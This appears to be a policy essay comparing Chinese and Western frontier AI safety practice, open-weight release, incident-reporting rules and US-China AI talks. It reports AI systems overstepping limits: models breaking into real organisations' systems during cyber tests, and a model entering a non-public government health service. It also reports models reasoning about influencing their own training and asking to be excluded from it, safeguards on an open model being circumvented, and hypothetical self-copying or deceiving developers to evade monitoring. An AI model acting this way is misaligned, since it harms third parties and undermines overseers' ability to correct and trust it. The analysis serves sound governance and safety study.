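They see one natural limit on misuse. The largest models need so much computing power that mainly well-resourced attackers could run and retrain them. They mainly recommend more caution before release, because so little can be done afterwards. They adopt the red and yellow lines of the updated Shanghai framework, and argue that an open-weight developer should act at a lower capability level than a closed one.

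Their list of risks leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be right about the evidence so far. In principle, though, open release removes one obstacle to a model running outside its developer's control, because the model could download its own weights instead of having to steal them.

Z.ai had already shown some of this caution with GLM-5.3. It launched the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen the safeguards. In a Reuters story by Baptista and Chen, one observer believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing open weights for safety reasons. Z.ai gave selected partners early access and planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. The plan closely resembled Anthropic's limited release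 of Mythos.

The delay is the best evidence in this comparison that a Chinese developer will give something up to reduce frontier risk. But Z.ai gave up little, and the delay provided little protection. Z.ai still published the weights, and Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards a month later. A programme for verified users also loses most of its purpose once anyone can download the model.

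In return for these risks, outsiders can examine the model directly. Researchers can study its internal workings, which they usually cannot do through a company's website, and defenders can run it on their own machines to look for flaws. Tse and colleagues consider being able to inspect a model a safety benefit in itself.

### Disclosure is not the same as safety

Z.ai lets outsiders examine its model but publishes little about its own tests, while Anthropic keeps its model closed and publishes a long account of it. Outside examination and a developer's published account can each reveal things that the other would not.

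In October 2026, staff at Apollo Research, a British safety laboratory, noticed in records of ordinary tests that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might shape future models through training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) worry that a model that reasons this way could behave well in training just to keep its real goals. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, and they do not claim to have found it faking good behavior. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of training that rewards results, which taught the model to think about what would earn a reward.

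OpenAI has reported the same kind of reasoning in one of its internal models, which sometimes even wrote requests for its outputs to be left out of training, so the problem is not specific to Chinese models. Outsiders found the behaviour in GLM-5.3, but the public knows about the OpenAI model only because the company chose to publish. Open weights would not have let outsiders check the behaviour fully. Højmark and Newman argue that it matters most during training, and published weights show only the finished model.

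Disclosure can also make a careful company look worse. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real systems during cyber tests. It found three by searching about 141,000 records, and the fourth only when preparing files for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million more records found nothing else as serious. A company that had never looked would have had nothing to report. The lack of similar reports from Chinese developers is therefore weak evidence that their models behave better, and no evidence that they behave worse.

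Outside checks of what happens inside companies are still almost entirely Western. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from agents that AI developers use internally. The participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that American leaders will not take Chinese speeches about safety seriously while all of China's frontier developers have worse safety and transparency practices than even Elon Musk's xAI.

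The transparency half of that complaint is easier to fix. Beijing could require its developers to publish test results, and Z.ai could publish a risk report as long as Anthropic's. The public would then know more about the danger, but would be hardly any safer if GLM-5.3's safeguards still failed most of the time. The strongest evidence that Anthropic's public models are safer than Z.ai's is that they are harder to misuse. METR's reviews give little reason to think that Anthropic has solved the problem of models that might act against their own developers, and there is no comparable review of Z.ai.

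## Whether both systems would recognise the same AI incident

A government that cannot inspect another country's AI companies depends on that country to report what goes wrong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither has published a threshold for using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the two governments' public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

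The two governments may not have the same technology in mind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving each country's "SI" (super intelligence) models, while the Chinese foreign ministry refers only to AI. The failure of an AI controller in a factory would be an AI incident, but few people would call the controller superintelligent.

Until the governments publish thresholds, the best guide to what each would report is the set of definitions its companies and officials already use.

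### The Chinese accident grades

China grades work accidents under the State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007), also known as Decree 493. An accident belongs to the highest grade for which it meets any one of three tests:

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct loss (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major (特别重大) | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more |
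| Major (重大) | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million |
| Larger (较大) | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million |
| General (一般) | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million |

The top grade starts at about $15 million in losses. California's threshold for an AI catastrophe is more than $1 billion.

People at the scene must tell the head of the company immediately, and the head has one hour to tell the local work-safety authority. For the two highest grades of accident, each level of government then has two hours to pass the report to the next, so a report that goes through county, city and province can legally take up to seven hours to reach Beijing. CBL Translations warns in a guide to the rules that executives can face long prison sentences for late or false reports.

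The grade also decides who investigates: the State Council for especially major accidents and provincial governments for major ones.

Translators use different English names for the grades. SHINE's *Safety director reports decline in accidents* calls the second grade "serious" and the top one "extremely serious". A Chinese official who reported a "major" incident through the channel might therefore mean a grade with fixed numerical thresholds, while the American recipient might take the word as a general description.

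Decree 493 covers accidents in production that hurt people or result in direct economic loss, whatever their cause, so it already covers those that involve AI. It does not assign a grade to an event that causes neither injury nor direct economic loss.

### Chinese rules for network and AI incidents

Chinese regulators use the same four grade names for network incidents. Under reporting rules in force since 1 November 2025, an incident is an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and applications in it. Possible causes include cyberattacks, vulnerabilities, human action and faults in software or hardware (DLA Piper, 2025). The event must also have a negative effect on the country, society or economy (Latham & Watkins, *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, 2025). An AI system's mistake could qualify, but only if it did some damage.

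According to PwC's *China’s cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026), companies have one to four hours to report the more serious incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, and most other companies have four. The 30-minute limit in CADE Project's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* applies when the department that supervises critical infrastructure then passes the worst cases on to the national authorities.

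The draft grading guide of December 2023 shows that the regulator considered the spread of illegal content a harm that could be as serious as a major blackout. An incident would reach the top grade if it caused 100 million yuan in direct losses, the same figure as in Decree 493. It would also reach that grade if it disrupted water, power, heating or transport for more than 10 million people, leaked the personal information of more than 100 million, or involved an attack on an important website that exposed a million viewers to illegal content.

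The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents uses the same four grades. It also adapts a principle from work safety by requiring whoever manages a line of business to manage the security of its data.

TC260, the standards committee, applied this approach to AI in September 2025 with an emergency guide for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), and into four levels of severity. Companies judge severity by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is one example of the highest level. *AI Safety in China #23* groups the incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and finds no mention of loss of control in the guide.

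If an American model flooded Chinese social media with political rumours, Beijing could consider it an incident of the highest severity. Many American officials would see it as either protected speech or an ordinary influence campaign, and might not think to send an alert through the incident channel.

### Risk grades with the names of accident grades

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework set its own five levels of risk, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The upper four look like the accident grades in a different translation. SHINE, for instance, also uses "extremely serious" for the worst accidents.

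Officials grade an accident afterwards by its deaths, injuries and losses, whereas the framework grades risk in advance, based on a system's intelligence, purpose and scale of use. TC260 kept these three factors in version 3.0, whose first appendix covers grading. According to 央广网, the new version puts more emphasis on matching precautions to the grade.

The familiar names should help officials who already know that a "major" problem needs senior attention. But they could also mislead, because a system with a low grade may still cause a terrible accident, and a "major" risk may never cause one.

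The larger problem is that two of the three factors depend on use. A popular medical chatbot would probably score high on both. An experimental model with no public application and only a few researchers using it could score low on both, even if it were the model most likely to escape its developer's control. It would then get a high grade only if its intelligence outweighed the other two factors. The planned national standard may not solve this, because its title, as SESEC gives it, refers to grading AI "applications", and a model still in the laboratory may not count as one.

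Version 3.0 does consider what a system can do by itself. In an interview published by 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained that agents and robots now have their own risk categories because their actions in virtual space can affect the physical world.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 distinguishes a danger from an event. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the danger, meaning the chance of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law excludes some risks, such as those from publicly accessible information and from lawful federal government activity.

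A "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

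Short summaries can make the list look broader than it is. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* mentions "loss of control" but omits the condition that someone must be hurt. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Deception is the only category that can qualify without injury or damage.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to Counsel Stack, the report must give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A Chinese accident report must instead include the number of casualties and an estimate of the losses.

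In the European Union, the safety chapter of the code of practice sets deadlines by type of incident. They run from the time when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
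| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Chinese deadlines are much shorter because rescuers may still be able to save lives. A fire is also easy to notice, whereas an AI developer may not know about an incident for months. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins by its own models only by searching old records. A deadline that starts at discovery does little to speed up a warning when the discovery itself comes late.

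### Three cases

Suppose an AI controller at a chemical plant contributes to an explosion that kills 12 people. Suppose separately that a model under test copies itself to an outside server and harms no one.

The remaining case is real. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first.

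| Definition | Explosion, 12 dead | Model copies itself, no harm | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decree 493 | Major accident; company reports within an hour | No | No |
| Chinese network incident rules | Only if a network, system or its data also suffered harm | Probably not, unless the copying damaged a system or its data | No, since nobody has yet used them to do damage |
| TC260 emergency guide | Probably not, unless an attacker tampered with a generative model | No category for it | No |
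| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Covers the risk; no duty to report | Covers the risk; no duty to report | Covers AI-assisted attacks; no duty to report |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Too few deaths, unless many more people were seriously hurt | Possibly, if the model could cause mass harm outside its developer's control | Probably not, unless a model could carry out the attack itself |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Yes, if the cause was loss of control of a frontier model | Only if the model deceived its developer outside a test for deception | No |
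| EU code of practice | Yes, if a model under the code was involved; 10 days, or 2 for critical infrastructure | Yes, within 5 days | No |

Both countries would recognise the explosion as an accident. American employers also have to report a death at work, within eight hours. Recognising it as an *AI* accident would be harder. Officials in Beijing would know the death toll the same day, but the first report does not have to say what software ran the plant. Investigators normally have 60 days to submit their findings, so the controller's role might not emerge for two months. In California, the company that built the underlying model would have to decide whether a wrong command amounted to loss of control or was just a mistake.

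Only the EU code clearly requires a report when a model copies itself. California's law might not, which is odd because legislators wrote it for frontier risks, and loss of control is one of the three it names. They required bodily injury so that companies wouldn't have to report trivial events, but this condition also excludes the warnings that come before a disaster.

In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Nobody was injured, so SB 53 would require a report only if the model had also deceived OpenAI. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework mentions such breakouts, but that passage does not require Chinese developers to report them.

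**The cryptographic weaknesses.** None of these definitions would have required an alert, although this case could have the widest consequences. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a briefing from Washington, that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The discovery showed a capability, but nothing had broken, nobody had lost control of a model, and the models had apparently done what their testers wanted.

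California might still have heard about it eventually through developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are too infrequent for a discovery like this. They are due only every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

China has a rule that comes closer. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report security flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The rule covers flaws in particular products, so it might not apply to a weakness in the mathematics they rely on. It also bars people from giving information about undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that made a similar discovery might therefore be unable to warn the US government directly, and the Chinese government would decide whether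 to do so.

### Counted harm and near misses

Like China's accident grades, the Californian law mostly applies after harm has occurred. Chinese work safety rules also include a list of "major accident hazards" that inspectors can act on before anyone is hurt. No Chinese or American regulator has published such a list for AI.

An advantage of counting harm is that the two governments can agree on the number of deaths without trusting each other's engineers. A threshold based on capability requires a test, and developers in both countries have struggled to tell when a model has crossed such a threshold. A threshold that is too low would also produce so many alerts that officials might stop reading them.

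Still, the incident channel would add least where harm is easiest to count, because foreign governments would learn of a fatal explosion from the news within hours. A warning would be most useful for events they cannot see, such as a model copying itself inside a laboratory's network or a mathematical discovery that a company has kept secret.

Governments also have the most reason to keep quiet about these cases. An alert about an explosion gives away little, but from an alert about a break in widely used cryptography, a rival would learn that the break exists and roughly where to look for it, and perhaps how good the sender's models are. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details. That could work for a model that escaped, since the sender could describe what the model did without explaining how to build it.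 It would be much harder for a cryptographic weakness, because its existence is itself sensitive.

Of the definitions compared here, the EU code goes furthest in combining the two approaches, because it lists both a death and a harmless escape. But the code is voluntary, and the AI Act itself defines a serious incident by actual harm. A developer that has not signed the code, as the large Chinese ones have not, could argue that a harmless escape does not count. California's provision on deception also connects the two approaches, but more narrowly. China's national emergency plan requires reports of small events that might become emergencies, which could easily cover an escaped model if officials knew about it and recognised the danger.

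TC260's framework contains most of the necessary descriptions but attaches no duty to them. If the grading standard gave enough weight to a system's intelligence, and regulators then required reports on the highest grades, China would have an alert rule based partly on capability. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, which sorts systems into tiers by expected harm and sets the response to each tier in advance. An official using expected harm can treat a near miss as serious because of what could have happened, but the weakness of this approach is that somebody has to estimate how likely that harm was.

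People in both countries have used nuclear safety as a model. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, uses the image of an AI "Chernobyl" to argue for safety thresholds and worst-case planning. The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for government agencies to set hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on those for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

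Decree 493 does not apply to accidents at nuclear facilities, and the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) also excludes them from its own accident rules. Nuclear regulators in China and the United States instead use a seven-level international scale. The upper levels depend mainly on how much radiation escapes and how much damage it does. An event can be rated at the lower levels because safety systems failed, even if no radiation escaped and no one was hurt.

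## What the United States and China have agreed, and what stopped them agreeing more

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on only a few things about AI, including the incident channel. They have also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons and set up an official dialogue. The American government says both leaders also want a human involved in major military operations. The two governments have not agreed to test models in the same way, to hold back a dangerous one or to slow down.

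One explanation for why the United States and China have not agreed on more is that they have different safety priorities. Officials who worry about political rumours and factory accidents have little to negotiate with officials who worry about engineered viruses. The other explanation is that the two governments are rivals, so neither would accept a limit that might help the other get ahead, even if both feared the same disaster.

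If differing priorities are the obstacle, the two governments should agree where their concerns overlap and fail to agree where they differ. If the obstacle is rivalry, they should agree on measures that let both sides keep their advantages, but not on any that would slow one of them down or expose its secrets, even when both fear the same risk.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Before the Geneva meeting, an American official quoted by the South China Morning Post (2024) said there would be no joint statement and no technical collaboration on frontier research.

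The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) shows whom each side sent:

- **United States:** Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.
- **China:** the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Party's central foreign affairs office.

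The leaders of the American team dealt with technology as a matter of national security. The Chinese team included the regulator that tests chatbots for political content and the two bodies that do most to promote AI in industry. The Ministry of Emergency Management, which oversees work safety, was not listed among the participants.

Each side also used the meeting to complain. The Americans "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", and in its readout China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. China also wanted to discuss global governance, which was among the topics Xinhua announced in advance, according to SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*.

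The talks then stalled. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) seem to partly blame the make-up of the delegations, since they want future ones to pair senior officials with real technical experts.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither country had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them, and it included no way to check compliance. It is still the firmest thing they have said together about AI, because each government published the commitment in its own readout.

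### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

There was no second round of AI talks in Geneva. The official talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and escalated the trade war with China. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the talks, and that a month later in Munich, Fu Ying, China's former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

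Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two countries would hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CGTN (2026). Beijing had reasons unrelated to AI safety to want talks. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), the Chinese government had economic troubles at home and hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls.

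By July the two sides were planning to meet in September to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition over them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious. Many of those covered by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they expected more American controls whatever happened.

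The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side, accompanied by Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

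Bessent proposed the incident channel there. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. It accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments published nearly identical terms, which can be compared in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

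| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

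Despite the Chinese wording, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. It also contains a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

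Both sides promised only to talk and to set up a channel for warnings, which is still useful, though they have not published the thresholds for issuing a warning. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than the leaders' personal diplomacy makes it.

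Three days after the visit ended, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the Americans but favoured the UN as the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's government rejects global AI rules, so the two sides also disagree about where their talks might lead.

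### Did the November round take place?

There is no public sign that a separate round of talks took place. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as due. No English-language report of a separate round seems to have appeared by 5 December, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one.

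Officials may have met without announcing it, postponed the round, or counted the leaders' conversation about AI on 19 November as the promised exchange. Neither government has published a shared testing method or any other result.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Three published accounts differ on what the two leaders agreed about AI.

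The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI safety. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is Xi's proposal, and the readout does not record an American reply.

Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

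Bessent gave the most specific account, to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it: that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would forbid an air-defence system from firing at an incoming missile by itself, because that is a military decision, while the second would allow it, because that is not the launch of a major operation.

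Xinhua's readout mentions neither version. Xi may well have agreed to something similar, since it fits the phrase about human control, but China has not published a commitment that anyone could hold it to. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, nine days later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. On this evidence, Shenzhen produced less than Lima, although it covered more topics. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

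### The proposal to slow down

The boldest proposal of the autumn came from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In September he proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", in which developers everywhere would advance the most capable models more slowly. He combined this with continued controls on the chips that China can buy.

Chip controls can be compatible with slowing down AI development. They help preserve the American lead, and a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind. They also give Washington something to bargain with. But to Beijing, the combination would look like a way of locking in the American lead.

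By answering "fearmongering", the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the danger as well as the terms. A government that shared Amodei's fear but disliked the chip controls could have offered to discuss a slowdown at the UN, or once the controls were gone. Beijing may have been protecting its bargaining position, or it may really think the risk is exaggerated.

Trump, who had called such fears a "hoax", did not want to slow down either. After meeting Xi in Washington, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. No government therefore proposed a slowdown to China. An American company proposed one, but both leaders opposed it.

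Anthropic's broader strategy has drawn a similar objection. The company has called for deeper safety talks with China alongside "sharper competitive denial". Domino Theory quoted Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, as replying that publicly describing Chinese progress as dependent on loopholes and illicit copying "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Triolo is objecting to public language, which a government could change without lifting any controls.

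### Chips and copying

Export controls are the longest-running grievance. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but nothing more advanced. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. After the trip, Bessent defended the controls and said the American lead was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

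The controls may be losing some of their value in negotiations. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips and the software to run them, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

Shortly before the summit, the United States also signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries, not including China. Asked about it on 16 November, the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed "small circles", China News Service reported.

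A newer dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

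Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). In the same report, an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. The United States has less reason to bargain if the official is right, because it could widen its lead by guarding its models better. If the other two are right, Chinese developers would keep advancing even if it did.

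The accusation also hinders the most practical safety work. To compare testing methods, each side would have to describe what its models can do and how their safeguards fail. An American developer who believes Chinese rivals are copying its models will hesitate to do that, and a Chinese developer has a similar reason to keep quiet if it expects American officials to cite its disclosures in the next round of sanctions.

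### Whose priorities are on the table?

Each government's choice of negotiators partly reflects how it sees AI. In Geneva the teams were badly matched, with American security officials facing Chinese diplomats, planners and regulators. By September 2026 both governments had assigned the AI talks to their tariff negotiators.

Bessent and He have the authority to make promises, and they already meet regularly. But neither runs an office that tests models, and a safety dialogue inside a trade negotiation can easily suffer when the negotiation goes wrong. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

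The topics each side has raised show different priorities. American officials have raised misuse, incident alerts, testing before release and human involvement in military decisions. Chinese officials have raised human control, global governance through the UN, wider access to AI's benefits and American restrictions. The Chinese topics match China's domestic policy fairly well, except that political content hardly appears in its public statements about the talks. Chinese officials presumably know that no American government would negotiate about it.

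Chinese and American concerns also overlap. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, names AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse as dangers that benefit neither country. It warns that, amid mistrust, a government could mistake an AI-related cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Bessent argued much the same, saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

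### Which explanation fits better?

Several of these episodes fit both explanations. The promise about nuclear weapons and the incident channel deal with accidents that both governments fear, and neither requires either country to give up a lead. The "minimum guardrails" may be vague because the two governments disagree about what to guard against, but Trump gave a simpler explanation, which is that the leaders did not try to define them.

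The American complaint in Geneva about Chinese misuse of AI is the episode most likely to be explained only by different priorities. American officials did not specify the misuse in their statement. If they meant surveillance and censorship, they were objecting to things the Chinese government considers part of keeping the country safe, and that disagreement would remain even if the technological race ended. The presence of China's internet regulator in Geneva is weaker evidence of different priorities, because the agency is the country's main AI regulator as well as its censor.

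Rivalry is the only explanation that fits the chip controls. Washington tightened them three days before a friendly summit, although Chinese safety policy had not become any worse. The distillation dispute is also about who gets ahead and by what means. A Chinese negotiator could call chip controls a safety issue, because China's official risk catalogue lists supply cut-offs as a safety risk. But Chinese officials listed cut-offs because of the rivalry. They would have no reason to list them if China could buy any chip it wanted and all else were the same.

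The lack of any agreement on cyberattacks or biological weapons also suggests that rivalry is an obstacle, because these are the risks on which the two governments' fears are most alike. China's security minister ranked cyberattacks second among the risks of AI, and the United States restricted the release of two Anthropic models because of them. If a shared worry were enough, the first common rule should have covered these risks, but the two governments have agreed only to talk and to send warnings. The dialogue is young and may still produce something, but each government also wants the best cyber capabilities for itself.

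The long gap between Geneva and New York is harder to interpret. During that time, Chinese official documents became more explicit about loss of control, which should have made talks easier if Chinese priorities had been the obstacle. The talks still lapsed, then resumed when trade relations improved, which favours rivalry as the explanation. But American priorities changed too. Trump's government initially dismissed worries about safety, and it proposed the incident channel only after American models had started to alarm its own officials. The talks therefore resumed partly because American priorities had shifted.

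The two governments have much the same priorities on slowing AI development. Both want the benefits quickly and are afraid of falling behind, and in September 2026 both dismissed the fear that would justify a slowdown. People who hold the frontier-risk view disagreed with both governments. It is therefore wrong to describe this episode as a cautious West failing to persuade a reckless China, or the reverse.

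Rivalry therefore explains more of what is missing, but not all of it, because rivals do sometimes accept limits. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The two superpowers trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial American talks with Chinese experts on military AI, said in a conversation published by Brookings (2026) that those talks rested on "mutual interest" and not on mutual trust. The Cold War governments accepted limits because they feared nuclear war more than they feared giving up a small advantage. Neither Trump nor Xi has yet acted as if AI were dangerous on that scale.

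The United States could test the rivalry explanation by offering China a trade. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening its chip controls in return for a safety pact. If Beijing then accepted limits on dangerous models, rivalry would have been the main obstacle. If it took the chips and still refused, the more likely obstacle would be its policy of putting development first. Neither government has publicly made such an offer. MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping export controls out of the talks because they want a modest exchange of technical practices that does not depend on a bargain.

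## Which safety agreements fit both sets of priorities

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, which would be one of the easier agreements for Washington and Beijing to make. Other proposals go as far as a worldwide halt to training more capable models, enforced by inspectors. The table compares five kinds of agreement, from easiest to hardest.

| Agreement | What each side would do | Chinese priority | Western priority | What a rival could learn | How a breach would come to light |
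|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warning | Name contacts and report serious incidents | Early warning of emergencies | News of escaped models and AI cyberattacks | What failed, and perhaps how capable the model is | Usually only if the incident became public |
| Exchange of testing methods | Explain how it tests models | A say in writing the standards | Better tests for dangerous capabilities | Ways to get more out of a model | Hard to detect, since either side could hold back its best tests |
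| Action against misuse by third parties | Share leads and make weapons harder to build | Public security | Preventing an engineered epidemic or a major cyberattack | Intelligence sources and weak points | Requests for help would go unanswered |
| Red lines | Rule out certain uses or behaviours | Human control of AI | Preventing loss of control and accidental war | Little, unless the deal includes checks | Often only after a disaster |
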